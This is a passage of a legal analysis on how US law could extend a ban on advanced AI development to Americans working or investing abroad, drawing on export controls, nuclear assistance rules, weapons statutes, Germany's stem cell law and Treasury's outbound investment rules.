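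Some courts look for an effect on commerce instead. In *United States v. Bollinger* (2015), the Fourth Circuit required only that the conduct have a demonstrable effect on foreign commerce, and upheld the law in the case of an American minister in Haiti. The Tenth Circuit also upheld it in *United States v. Durham*, about an American who had travelled to Kenya, finding it enough that Congress could rationally have seen a connection with foreign commerce.

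The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, has been more sceptical. In *United States v. Al-Maliki* (2015) it doubted that the Foreign Commerce Clause covered unpaid abuse abroad, but upheld the conviction because the defendant had not objected in time and any error was not obvious. It had to decide the issue seven years later, when Micky Rife, who had moved from the United States to Cambodia, challenged his conviction for abusing two girls there. Writing for the majority, Judge Kethledge (2022) concluded that the clause did not support the conviction. According to a summary in The Federal Docket, the court distinguished Rife's conduct from activity abroad that might count as commercial.

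This distinction would favour the government in most AI cases. The engineer earns a salary from a company that trains models to sell, including to American customers. A court could uphold a ban on her work because it is commercial, without deciding what Congress may do about unpaid conduct. The harder case would be an American at a British university who develops a powerful model without pay and gives it away. Prosecutors could argue that a free competitor affects the market, but judges who agreed with Kethledge might find that effect too remote. Any theory that depended on travel between the two countries would also not reach a citizen who was born in London and had never visited the United States.

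A treaty would give Congress a firmer legal basis. Rife still lost his appeal because the United States had joined an international agreement against the sexual exploitation of children, and the court held that Congress could punish him to carry out that agreement. The D.C. Circuit (2019) had already upheld the same law on this basis in the case of Joseph Park, an American living in Vietnam. It asked whether the law was rationally related to implementing the agreement, which required countries to criminalise certain acts by their nationals wherever they happened. The judges treated the Foreign Commerce Clause as additional support.

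The principle goes back to *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), where the Supreme Court held that Congress could protect migratory birds to carry out a treaty with Britain, whether or not it could have done so without one. An AI treaty would work the same way if it required each member to ban dangerous development by its citizens abroad. The university researcher's lack of pay would then matter much less, because the government would no longer have to show a link to commerce.

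Even the treaty power is not a completely secure basis for such a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Foreign Commerce Clause Power Questioned* (2022) reads the *Rife* opinion as an invitation to the Supreme Court to reconsider its treaty rulings. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), three justices wanted to limit what Congress can do under a treaty, and two of them, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, are still on the Court. An AI agreement would probably survive narrower rules, because a shared danger that no country can control alone is among the strongest subjects for a treaty. A formal treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

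### Due process for citizens and foreigners

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive people of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Some courts have read this as a limit on prosecuting foreigners for what they do abroad. In *United States v. Davis* (1990), a case about a foreign captain whose boat was carrying marijuana towards California, the Ninth Circuit required a sufficient "nexus", or connection, between the defendant and the United States. The court reasoned that a prosecution without one could be arbitrary or fundamentally unfair. It found a connection in the plan to bring the drugs to California. Other courts, mainly in cases about drug ships, have not required such a connection.

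A British engineer at London Ltd who trains a model on servers in Texas has an obvious connection to the United States. If she uses servers in Norway but the company plans to sell the model to Americans, prosecutors can still argue that there is a connection. Their argument is much weaker if the company has no American customers, money or equipment. In *United States v. Al Kassar* (2011), the Second Circuit accepted a case against foreign arms dealers caught in an undercover operation abroad because they had agreed to supply weapons for killing Americans, an aim that an engineer at an ordinary AI company does not have.

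An American engineer would struggle to make this argument, since her citizenship is itself a connection to the United States. *Blackmer* supports the government here, and the Congressional Research Service finds that courts have fairly uniformly left decisions about applying laws abroad to Congress. She would have a better chance arguing lack of notice, because due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. If a ban depended on whether a model could deceive people or greatly speed up AI research, she might not know until after training whether she had broken it. A researcher in California could make the same complaint, so this problem comes from how the offence is defined rather than from its reach abroad.

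Civil cases raise the separate issue of whether an American court has authority over a foreign company. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that treats the PLO and the Palestinian Authority as having accepted the jurisdiction of US courts if they do certain things, such as paying people who attacked Americans or the attackers' families. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment limits federal courts less strictly than the Fourteenth Amendment limits state courts.

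Congress could try something similar with AI, for example by treating any foreign developer that takes American money as accepting the jurisdiction of federal courts. *Fuld* would help to defend that law, but the statute in that case was narrow and concerned attacks on Americans, and the justices did not decide how far Congress could go. Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would have removed territorial limits under the Fifth Amendment altogether, a view that a contributor to Transnational Litigation Blog has since disputed. The ruling also concerned where victims could sue, so it did not settle whether Congress may make it a crime for a British engineer to work on advanced AI in London.

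### Wording that would apply a ban abroad

Congress could answer the question of wording in two sentences:

> No United States person, wherever located, may develop a covered system or knowingly fund its development. There is extraterritorial jurisdiction over an offense under this section.

The second sentence uses a formula from other criminal statutes, according to an older Congressional Research Service survey. With both sentences in place, a court would not need to decide whether the law's main concern was writing code in London or renting chips in Texas. It would still apply the statute's exact terms, so London Ltd would stay outside the ban unless the definition of a US person included controlled foreign companies.

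A ban would need separate wording to give private people a right to sue. In *RJR Nabisco*, the justices agreed that RICO's criminal provisions could apply abroad, but ruled four to three that private people could sue only over injuries in the United States. People harmed abroad could not easily turn instead to the Alien Tort Statute, an old law on suits by foreigners, because the Court held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* (June 2026) that federal judges may not recognise new kinds of claims under it.

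Foreign governments and their agencies are normally immune from lawsuits in American courts, which could protect state-owned laboratories from civil suits under an AI ban. Congress can remove that immunity by statute. In *Exxon Mobil v. Corporación CIMEX*, also from June 2026, the Court held that the Helms-Burton Act, a sanctions law aimed at Cuba, had removed it for Cuban state companies in suits under the Act, as Transnational Litigation Blog reports. An AI ban would have to be equally clear if Congress wanted courts to hear civil cases against a foreign state-owned laboratory.

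Even with better drafting, judges would have to decide whether the Foreign Commerce Clause covers the unpaid researcher at a British university, and whether due process allows a case against a foreigner with no American ties. Courts in Ohio and California might reach different answers until the Supreme Court ruled. Better drafting also would not bring the engineer back from London.

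## Rules in force on what Americans may do for foreign employers

American law already limits what citizens may do for employers abroad, even when the job involves no American goods or money. Most of these limits concern weapons, nuclear technology or China, and none would stop an American from training a powerful model for an ordinary European company. But Congress could borrow from them to ban such work, because they already specify which jobs are covered and how much an employee must know about the project for the rule to apply.

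### Support for foreign weapons programmes

The main rule is 15 CFR 744.6, a regulation that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, uses to carry out section 1753 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That section directs the president to control what US persons do, wherever they are, in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration*.

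A US person may not "support" such weapons without a licence in the places that the regulation lists, which for chemical and biological weapons means anywhere in the world. The regulation also forbids support for military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. It uses the usual definition of a US person, which excludes foreign subsidiaries, but adds refugees.

Support covers much more than building the weapon. According to the government's online text, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, it includes shipping foreign-made goods between two foreign countries and performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may help the forbidden project, such as financing or negotiating for it. An American accountant in Dubai who arranged a loan for a biological weapons laboratory would therefore need a licence, as would an American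 scientist who worked at the laboratory. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons* notes that the weapons ban had existed for years before BIS spelled out what support meant in March 2021.

The rule applies only if the accountant knows that her work may help the laboratory. Export regulations count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and officials can infer knowledge if she deliberately avoided finding out. BIS would refuse her a licence if her help would contribute materially to the weapon. For help to military intelligence, it starts from a presumption of refusal.

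### Chip plants in China

In October 2022 BIS extended the regulation to Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. It did not need a new statute, because the regulation already let BIS "inform" US persons that an activity could involve support for a weapons programme and therefore needs a licence. BIS can do this by writing to one company or by publishing a notice that binds everyone. It used a published notice for chip plants.

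An American then needed a licence to deliver or service equipment for such a plant, even if the equipment was entirely foreign. Some American employees left Chinese chip firms soon afterwards. The current text covers plants whose owners are headquartered in China, Macau or another country in BIS's Country Group D:5, mainly countries under US arms embargoes.

The restriction applies to people who authorise a delivery, carry it out or service the equipment, not to everyone who works for a Chinese chip company. Clerical staff who arrange the shipping or prepare the financial documents are exempt. So is work not directly connected to supplying or servicing particular items for advanced chip production. An American manager in Shanghai who approves the delivery of an etching machine from a Japanese supplier needs a licence, but her American colleague who writes the company's marketing material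 does not.

BIS has amended the regulation five times since October 2022, and it now exempts some Americans depending on their employer. An American needs no licence for this chip work if the employer has its headquarters in the United States or in one of two groups of mostly friendly countries, unless a company based in China or another D:5 country owns a majority of the employer. The Netherlands, Japan, Britain and Switzerland are in these groups. An American technician could service a Dutch machine in a Chinese factory for the machine's Dutch manufacturer without a licence, but would need one to do the same job for a Chinese repair firm. The test also applies to freelancers, so whether they need a licence can depend on the client.

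The exclusion makes sense for chips, since allied governments can control what their own companies sell to China. The Dutch government, for example, has its own licensing rules for advanced chipmaking machines. The same exclusion would defeat an AI ban unless allied governments had bans too, because it would exempt the British and French laboratories that American engineers would be most likely to join.

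BIS also exempts published information and the results of fundamental research from the chip restrictions, but not from the older weapons prohibitions. A published AI paper can describe a training method well enough for another laboratory to use it. A ban with the same exemption might stop an American from running a large training job in London but still let her publish the method that made it possible.

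### Training AI for military or weapons uses

In May 2025, as it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance applying the regulation to AI training. The withdrawn rule, from the last days of the Biden administration, laid out worldwide controls on advanced chips and model weights. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls* (2025), a US person may need a licence to do any work that helps train a model for a party headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. This applies only if the person knows both that the work may help with the training and that the model will serve a military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purpose.

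An American at a Singapore data centre could therefore help a Chinese bank train a model to detect card fraud. She would need a licence if she knew that the customer wanted the model for Chinese military intelligence. The rule is harder to apply when the customer is a Chinese company that trains a general-purpose model and sells it to both banks and the army, because she may not know which buyers will use it or for what.

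How far the guidance extends therefore depends on how readily BIS infers knowledge. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* argues that the statement puts cloud providers on notice that Chinese customers may be training models for such purposes, which could let BIS treat the providers as knowing it. If BIS took the same view of individuals, the guidance could discourage Americans from working on almost any large Chinese model. A court, however, might be less willing to punish an engineer based on a general warning.

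BIS also said it could add foreign companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods, even if they had not broken any export rule. That would give BIS some leverage over a Singaporean data centre that employed no Americans.

The guidance left the regulation unchanged. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) describes the guidance as a statement of BIS's enforcement posture. As of 13 August 2026, the regulation had last been amended in January 2025, and its text did not mention AI models or training compute. Any limit on AI training still depended on how BIS interpreted the provisions on weapons and military intelligence.

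This makes the regulation a weak basis for a general AI ban. The related scope rule, *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers only specific activities of US persons "wherever located", all related to weapons proliferation or military intelligence. BIS could inform Americans that any training run above some size might support a weapons programme, since a capable model could help someone design a pathogen. But that would stretch a rule about helping weapons makers to cover a Swiss company that sells office software. Congress could avoid this argument by passing a statute on AI itself.

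### Nuclear help without nuclear goods

The Department of Energy's rule on nuclear assistance, 10 CFR Part 810, is closer to what an AI ban would need because it restricts peaceful work. It implements section 57 b.(2) of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires Americans to get the energy secretary's authorisation before taking part in producing "special nuclear material" (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) outside the United States. Since reactors and their fuel involve these materials, the rule covers much of the ordinary nuclear power industry.

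Part 810 applies to technology transfers at home or abroad, even when nothing is sent. The text at CustomsMobile defines assistance to include instruction, skills, training and "working knowledge". A retired American engineer who explained reactor fuel design to a foreign utility from memory would be providing assistance. American companies are also responsible for their foreign subsidiaries to the extent that they control what the subsidiaries do.

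The rule sorts the work by country and by how sensitive it is. A general authorisation applies automatically, though the person or company usually has to report the activity. For a specific authorisation, the engineer has to apply and wait for the energy secretary's decision.

| | Country on the approved list | Any other country |
|---|---|---|
| Most work on power reactors and their fuel | General authorisation | Specific authorisation |
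| Enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and other sensitive work | Specific authorisation | Specific authorisation |

The US Department of Energy adopted its list of approved countries in 2015, as part of what its *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) calls the first comprehensive update of the rules since 1986. Under the earlier rules, according to Steptoe's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule*, activities had a general authorisation unless they fell within an exception. Americans must now apply before helping with even an unlisted country's ordinary nuclear projects.

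The department added the Philippines and Singapore to the list in November 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025). Thailand followed in 2026, bringing the total to 51 destinations, as the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced in June. An American who advises a Thai utility on an ordinary power reactor no longer needs advance approval, but would still need it to help Thailand enrich uranium.

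The energy secretary may grant a specific authorisation only if the work would not be "inimical" to American interests, and the State Department must agree. Officials consider whether the recipient country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepts international inspections and has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. They also consider whether it could get similar help elsewhere. This last factor would matter for AI, because refusing to authorise an American would have little effect if the foreign laboratory could hire an equally skilled Canadian.

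Part 810 makes it easier to help with safety. According to eCFR's *Generally authorized activities*, an American may help deal with a radiological emergency if the department has advance notice and does not object within 48 hours. An American may also give safety advice for certain existing civilian reactors if the department approves the work in writing within 45 days. Full-time employees of the International Atomic Energy Agency have a general authorisation too. An AI ban could make similar allowances for Americans who help a foreign laboratory contain a dangerous model or who join an international inspectorate.

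Nuclear officials can sort countries by decades of treaty membership and inspection records, but no comparable system exists for AI. The State Department would have to judge whether Britain's or Switzerland's controls were good enough, and a country left off the approved list would probably treat that as a diplomatic insult. Part 810 also exempts publicly available technology and the results of fundamental research. Copying those exemptions into an AI ban would leave the same gap as copying BIS's exemption for chip research.

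### Crimes involving weapons of mass destruction

Four criminal statutes in Title 18 of the US Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, apply to Americans abroad who work with weapons of mass destruction. None of them provides for licensing private weapons work. An American who knowingly develops a biological weapon, or knowingly helps a foreign state develop one, can be imprisoned for life.

| Section | Main conduct covered | Words that apply it abroad | Related treaty |
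|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | Developing or possessing biological weapons, or helping a foreign state to do so | "committed by or against a national of the United States" | Biological Weapons Convention |
| 229 | Developing, possessing or using chemical weapons | "committed by a national of the United States" | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| 831 | Unlawful dealings in nuclear material | Applies where the "offender or a victim" is a US national | Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material |
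| 832 | Helping a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism with a mass-destruction weapons programme | "extraterritorial Federal jurisdiction" | None in particular |

The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* confirms that the biological and nuclear statutes apply abroad when the offender is a US national. It says the same of an older chemical weapons statute, which section 229 later replaced.

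These laws mostly cover a narrower group of Americans than the export rule does. A "national" is a citizen or one of a small number of noncitizens, mainly from American Samoa, who owe allegiance to the United States. A permanent resident is not a national. If a green-card holder made a biological weapon in Zurich, his immigration status alone would not bring him under section 175, although 15 CFR 744.6 would still forbid the work. An AI ban that copied the word "national" would leave out many foreign-born researchers at American laboratories who have green cards.

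Three of the statutes implement treaties. The conventions on chemical weapons and nuclear material require each member to apply its law to its own nationals abroad. The Biological Weapons Convention does not expressly require this, but Congress extended that statute to Americans abroad anyway. Section 832 does not implement any particular treaty. Congress can therefore apply a ban to nationals abroad without a treaty, although the court rulings on foreign commerce suggest that a treaty would make its power to do so more secure.

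The weapons laws are a poor model for defining an AI offence. A vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may handle the same pathogen, and section 175 distinguishes them mainly by purpose. It forbids developing an agent "for use as a weapon", and a separate possession offence exempts amounts justified by protective or peaceful research. A ban on advanced AI could not distinguish engineers by purpose, because its supporters fear that a model could escape human control even if its developers only wanted to cure cancer.

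### Germany's ban on stem cell research

Germany's restrictions on embryonic stem cell research are a closer parallel to an AI ban, because other democracies allowed the research. The Embryo Protection Act of 1990 forbade destroying embryos to obtain stem cells, but it did not cover importing cells that foreign scientists had made. In 2000 the neuroscientist Oliver Brüstle applied for funding for a project that needed imported cells, and parliament then debated the gap for two years. The Stem Cell Act of 2002 banned importing and using embryonic stem cells, except for approved research on cells made before 1 January 2002.

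Anyone who used such cells without approval could go to prison for up to three years. The Act did not say where the use had to take place. Taupitz explains in *The German Stem Cell Act* that most legal writers came to think it covered only cells in Germany, but nobody could be sure the courts would agree.

German scientists who stayed at home could still risk prosecution by collaborating with foreign teams. German criminal law can treat close collaborators as joint offenders and hold each responsible for what the others do. A scientist in Bonn who designed an experiment with a colleague in London could have committed an offence when the colleague used newer cells, even though the work was legal in Britain and no cells had entered Germany. Stafford reported in *Stem cell collaboration illegal* that officials and legal experts thought German scientists could be prosecuted even for collaborating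 with foreign colleagues on new cell lines.

Professors who did the work abroad themselves had a further problem. German criminal law applies more strictly to public officials abroad than to ordinary citizens abroad, and members of public universities can count as officials. The Scientist's *DFG seeks to clarify stem cell rules* reported a legal opinion for the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, which advised professors to be careful when working abroad. A German employed only by a private company in London faced much less legal risk.

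The law seems to have discouraged research. Taupitz writes that German scientists rarely managed to join international projects, and that the foundation knew of researchers who had avoided the field or left it. However, the Act also limited scientists to old, poor-quality cell lines, which would have put many off even if work abroad had carried no legal risk. Taupitz was also a critic of the restrictions. His account is good evidence that scientists feared prosecution, but it cannot show how much of the damage that fear caused.

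In April 2008 parliament voted 346 to 228 for a bill by Röspel, Aigner and colleagues (2008). It moved the cut-off date for stem cells to 1 May 2007 and limited the offence of using them to cells located in Germany. Its sponsors wanted to remove legal uncertainty for scientists in international projects, and pointed out that the constitution requires criminal laws to be clear. Under the new wording, neither the scientist in Bonn nor a professor in London would break the Stem Cell Act by using cells that stayed in Britain.

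Some opponents of a later cut-off date also wanted to end the uncertainty about foreign work. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes* (Hinz, Klöckner and colleagues, 2008) proposed the same territorial limit without moving the date. The limit is still in the *Stammzellgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2002), as last amended in 2017.

Parliament kept some control over foreign research. A scientist in Germany who helps a foreign team destroy embryos for stem cells can still commit a crime under the Embryo Protection Act. Stafford's *Germany drafts stem cell plan* describes an earlier study for the German Research Foundation that warned scientists about this. Röspel and colleagues deliberately left that liability in place. The reform therefore let Germans study cells that already existed abroad, but it did not let them help make new ones while working in Germany.

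American legislators would face a similar choice about collaboration. A ban on AI development that didn't say where it applied might worry a researcher in Boston who advised a laboratory in Paris as much as it worried an American who worked in Paris. Legislators would also have a stronger reason than Germany did to cover foreign work, because supporters of an AI ban fear harm that would cross borders, while stem cell research abroad posed no danger to people in Germany.

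### Which design would suit an AI ban

These laws differ most in what triggers them and in whether a person can get permission.

| Law | Trigger | Permission | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 CFR 744.6, weapons and military intelligence | Purpose, and usually country | Licence, rarely available | Knowing that the work may help |
| 15 CFR 744.6, chip plants | Activity, country and employer | Licence, often with a presumption of refusal | Knowing that the activity falls within the rule |
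| 10 CFR Part 810 | Activity and country | General or specific authorisation | No harmful purpose needed |
| Title 18 weapons crimes | Purpose or type of weapon | No licence for private weapons work | Usually knowledge |
| German Stem Cell Act before 2008 | Activity, with the place unclear | Approval for each project | Intent |

Part 810 is the best starting point for an AI ban, because it applies to a defined activity even when everyone involved has peaceful aims. An AI rule based on it could also reward countries that adopt their own controls. If Switzerland's controls were as strict as the American ones, Washington could add it to the approved list and let Americans work there under Swiss supervision. How much this would persuade Switzerland would depend on how much its laboratories needed American staff.

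A list of approved countries would also be open to political pressure. American companies with laboratories in a friendly country would lobby to have it approved, and diplomats might support them for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A flat ban would avoid this lobbying, but it might force an American safety researcher in Zurich to stop useful work. Congress could keep the flat ban for the largest training runs and allow licences for safety work, much as Part 810 treats enrichment more strictly than reactor safety.

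### An American engineer in Zurich

Suppose an American citizen works for a Swiss-owned laboratory in Zurich. She is helping to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. The laboratory plans to sell the model to European businesses, and Swiss law allows the project.

None of the American rules described above would stop her today. BIS's weapons rule does not apply because she has no reason to think her work will help a weapons programme or a foreign military intelligence service. Its chip rule concerns the supply and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and would exempt her anyway because her employer is Swiss. Part 810 does not cover ordinary AI development. The weapons crimes do not apply either, because she is not knowingly helping anyone make a weapon, even if a customer might one day misuse the model to design a pathogen.

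That would change if a Chinese company hired the laboratory to train the model and she learned that it was for Chinese military intelligence. She would then need a BIS licence, which she would be unlikely to get. Her Swiss colleagues would not need one to continue, although BIS could put the laboratory on the Entity List.

Part 810 counts algorithms and computer code as technical data if they can affect the production of special nuclear material. If the laboratory asked her to build a model for designing uranium centrifuges, she would probably need a specific authorisation, even if the customer was a Swiss energy company with peaceful aims.

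To stop her from training the general-purpose model, Congress would have to ban the activity itself, whatever its purpose and whoever the employer was. It could adapt BIS's wording on employment:

> No United States person, wherever located, may perform any contract, service or employment that the person knows will assist a covered training run.

The statute would have to define a covered training run by size or by some other test that an American employee could apply before training began. It should also say that the ban applies regardless of the employer's nationality, so that nobody could read the Bureau of Industry and Security's exclusion for allied companies into it.

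The word "assist" would cover more people than Congress might want to punish. An American who cleaned the laboratory's offices would be assisting the run in a sense, as would the company's American lawyer. BIS's exemption for clerical work partly solves this problem, but it would not settle whether the ban covers an engineer who maintained the cooling system. Congress could list the jobs it cared about most, such as designing the model, preparing its training data and operating the computers. The laboratory might then give its American staff other job titles, so the list should describe the work people do rather than their titles.

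It could also be difficult to prove what an American employee knew. She might work on one part of the training code without knowing how many operations the full run would use. If the law required actual knowledge, her employer could protect her by keeping the total from her. Part 810 withholds authorisation from anyone who "knows or has reason to know" that the work is meant to help build a nuclear explosive. A similar test would make it harder for senior engineers to plead ignorance, since they could usually estimate the size of a run from the number of chips and the length of the job. The test would be harsh on a junior programmer who had never seen the rest of the project, but Congress could limit her penalty to a civil fine.

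She would also need time to leave. If the ban took effect overnight, she could commit a crime by going to work the next morning, and resigning abruptly might breach her Swiss contract. A grace period of a few months would let her hand over her work, but also let the laboratory train her replacement. The laboratory and its Swiss engineers could then lawfully finish the model without her.

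## Rules in force on American money invested abroad

American law would let Americans invest in an AI laboratory in Zurich, since Treasury's outbound investment rule covers only companies with links to China. In writing that rule, Treasury had to decide which AI systems, kinds of deal and people to cover. Congress would face the same choices if it banned Americans from funding AI in other countries.

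### An emergency order about China

President Biden started the programme on 9 August 2023 with Executive Order 14105. He relied mainly on IEEPA, the sanctions law, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Biden found such a threat in China's progress in technology for its military, intelligence and surveillance services, and concluded that some American investments could make the threat worse.

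The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) contains the detailed regulations. American investors often give a young company management advice, introductions to skilled staff and a reputation that attracts other investors, so Treasury focused the rule on deals likely to bring both capital and this kind of help.

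Treasury does not approve deals in advance. Investors must work out for themselves whether the rule prohibits a deal, requires them to report it, or does neither. They have 30 days after completing a reportable deal to notify Treasury.

### Which companies and deals the rule covers

The rule applies only if the company receiving the investment is a "covered foreign person". In most cases this means a Chinese company that does certain work on chips, quantum technology or AI. A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated, headquartered or mainly run in China, Hong Kong or Macau.

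A company outside China also counts if Chinese people or companies hold at least half of its shares, its votes or the voting power on its board, or if the Chinese government can direct its management. For example, a Singaporean AI developer would count if six of its ten directors were Chinese citizens without US citizenship or permanent residence. The rule can also cover a company with no Chinese owners if it has a stake in a covered Chinese business and that business accounts for more than half of the company's revenue, profit or spending.

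The deal must also be a "covered transaction", which includes buying shares or debt that can convert into shares, forming certain joint ventures with Chinese partners, and setting up operations in China to do the listed work. A loan counts if it gives the lender rights like an owner's, such as a share of the profits or a seat on the board. Ordinary loans, consulting contracts and technology licenses do not count unless someone uses them to evade the rule.

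For AI, the treatment of a deal depends on what the company's system is for and how much computing went into training it.

| AI system the covered company develops | Treatment of the deal |
|---|---|
| Designed only for, or intended for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
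| Designed for military or surveillance use among other uses | Must report |
| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Must report |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations | Must report |
| Any other system | No restriction |

An American fund could therefore buy shares in a Chinese company that had trained a translation model with 10^24 operations, but would have to report the purchase. If the company were on certain government lists, such as BIS's Entity List, the purchase would be illegal.

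A company that makes substantive changes to another company's model, such as removing its safeguards, counts as "developing" it, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). Adapting a model strictly for a company's own internal, non-commercial use usually does not count.

### What an investor has to find out

The rule generally applies only if the investor knows the relevant facts. Knowledge includes having reason to know a fact and, as under the export regulations, being aware that it is highly probable. An investor who fails to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" can be responsible for what that inquiry would have revealed.

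If a Shanghai developer refuses to tell a fund how much computing its latest model took, Treasury could treat the refusal as a warning sign. If the fund invested anyway and the model turned out to have taken more than 10^25 operations, the fund could not safely claim it didn't know. Treasury would also consider what the fund could have learned from public sources and what written assurances it had sought.

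The investor does not have to monitor the company after the deal. If a software firm starts military AI work two years later, the original investment remains lawful unless the investor knew, or had reason to know, that it would. An investor who later learns that the deal would have fallen under the rule from the start must report it within 30 days.

An AI ban would need to be especially clear about future plans, because laboratories often raise money for training runs that have not begun. Treasury's definition of knowledge helps because it includes awareness that something will probably happen.

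### Investments that the rule exempts

Americans may buy publicly traded shares in a covered Chinese company on an exchange in any country. They may also buy shares in American index funds and mutual funds that invest in such companies. These exceptions do not apply if the investor gets rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders.

A separate exception covers limited partners, who invest in a fund but do not run it. An American limited partner in a foreign fund is exempt if it commits no more than $2 million, or if the fund is bound by contract not to use the partner's money for covered deals. An American pension fund that joins a Delaware fund does not need this exception, because the Delaware fund is a US person and must obey the rule itself.

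Employees may accept shares in a covered company as part of their pay. American parent companies may keep funding work that their foreign subsidiaries were doing before 2 January 2025, and investors may honour binding commitments they made to funds before that date. Treasury can also exempt an individual deal in the national interest.

These exceptions make sense if the aim is to stop Americans from giving Chinese companies advice and connections, since someone who buys a few listed shares usually provides neither. The exceptions would suit an AI ban less well, because training a large model is expensive and a passive investor's money buys as many chips as an active investor's. If Congress copied the exception for traded shares, a foreign laboratory could list on a stock exchange and then sell more shares to American pension funds.

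### Americans who work for foreign funds

A foreign fund is not a US person, so the rule does not bar it from investing in Chinese AI. But an American who helps run the fund may not "knowingly direct" a deal that would be illegal for an American investor. She directs a deal if she has authority to make or substantially participate in the fund's decisions, alone or in a group, and uses that authority to order or approve it. Officers, directors and other executives have this authority.

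In one of the U.S. Department of the Treasury's examples, an American officer of a foreign company breaks the rule by voting, as a member of its investment committee, to buy shares in a Chinese developer of quantum computers. An American accountant who checks the developer's finances on management's instructions does not break the rule, because he cannot make decisions for the company. Both may keep working for the company after it invests.

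The officer could have avoided the violation by recusing herself from the formal decision and any recommendation, from work on the deal's documents, and from negotiations with the Chinese company. Her colleagues could then have approved the investment, and the recusal provision would not have required her to give up any share of the profit.

The rule also binds foreigners while they are in the United States. A British partner in the same fund may vote for the deal from London, but he would break the rule by voting for it during a business trip to New York.

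Recusal removes an American's judgement and contacts from the deal, which serves Treasury's aim of withholding that kind of help. It does much less to keep money from a laboratory, because a large foreign fund with experienced British and French partners could invest almost as easily without one American's help.

### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $368,136 in December 2024 and rises with inflation. Under IEEPA, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both. Treasury can also make an investor sell a prohibited stake.

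The fixed sum matters for small deals. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) describes an American company that failed to report an investment of about $92,478 by a Chinese fund it controlled. Twice that amount is about $185,000, so Treasury could not have imposed the $200,000 penalty on that basis alone.

### What the COINS Act changes

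On 18 December 2025 President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) as part of the annual defence bill. Biden's programme had depended on an executive order that a later president could have revoked. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* points out that ending the programme would now effectively require Congress. The Act is part of the Defense Production Act of 1950, so the programme has a statutory basis separate from IEEPA.

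COINS authorises funding for staff and for outreach to industry, and requires Treasury to set up a process for finding deals that investors failed to report. It adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) notes that the act also covers Venezuela, but only while Nicolás Maduro's government is in power. The technologies it adds are supercomputing and hypersonic systems, such as missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Treasury may add other technologies after consulting Congress and the public.

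These changes need new regulations, which the U.S. Department of the Treasury must issue by 13 March 2027. It proposed them on 22 October 2026 in *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) and is accepting comments until 7 December. The current rule remains in force. The proposed list of countries leaves out Venezuela, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein.

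Treasury has proposed rules that go further than COINS required. They would add biotechnology, including work on many medicines and biofuels. For AI, they would replace the table of uses and thresholds with a ban on investing in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI, so the phrase covers AI in general. A Chinese company that made warehouse robots could be covered even if nobody thought its software was close to human ability.

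Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) interprets the change as recognizing that AI is advancing too fast for any single measure to pick out advanced models. If so, the Sanders and Casar bill may have the same problem, because its pause depends on a single computing threshold. But Treasury can do without a threshold only because the US government is willing to give up nearly all private American investment in Chinese AI companies. A worldwide ban on funding "any AI system" would also stop Americans from backing a Danish firm that uses AI to read X-rays, so it would need some way to identify the dangerous projects.

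The proposal would also cover more companies outside China. At present, private Chinese ownership generally brings a foreign company under the rule only if it reaches at least half of the shares or votes. Under the proposal, a contractual power to direct the company's management would be enough, according to Rhodium Group. Treasury would also look at where a company does most of its business, partly to deal with cases like Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore.

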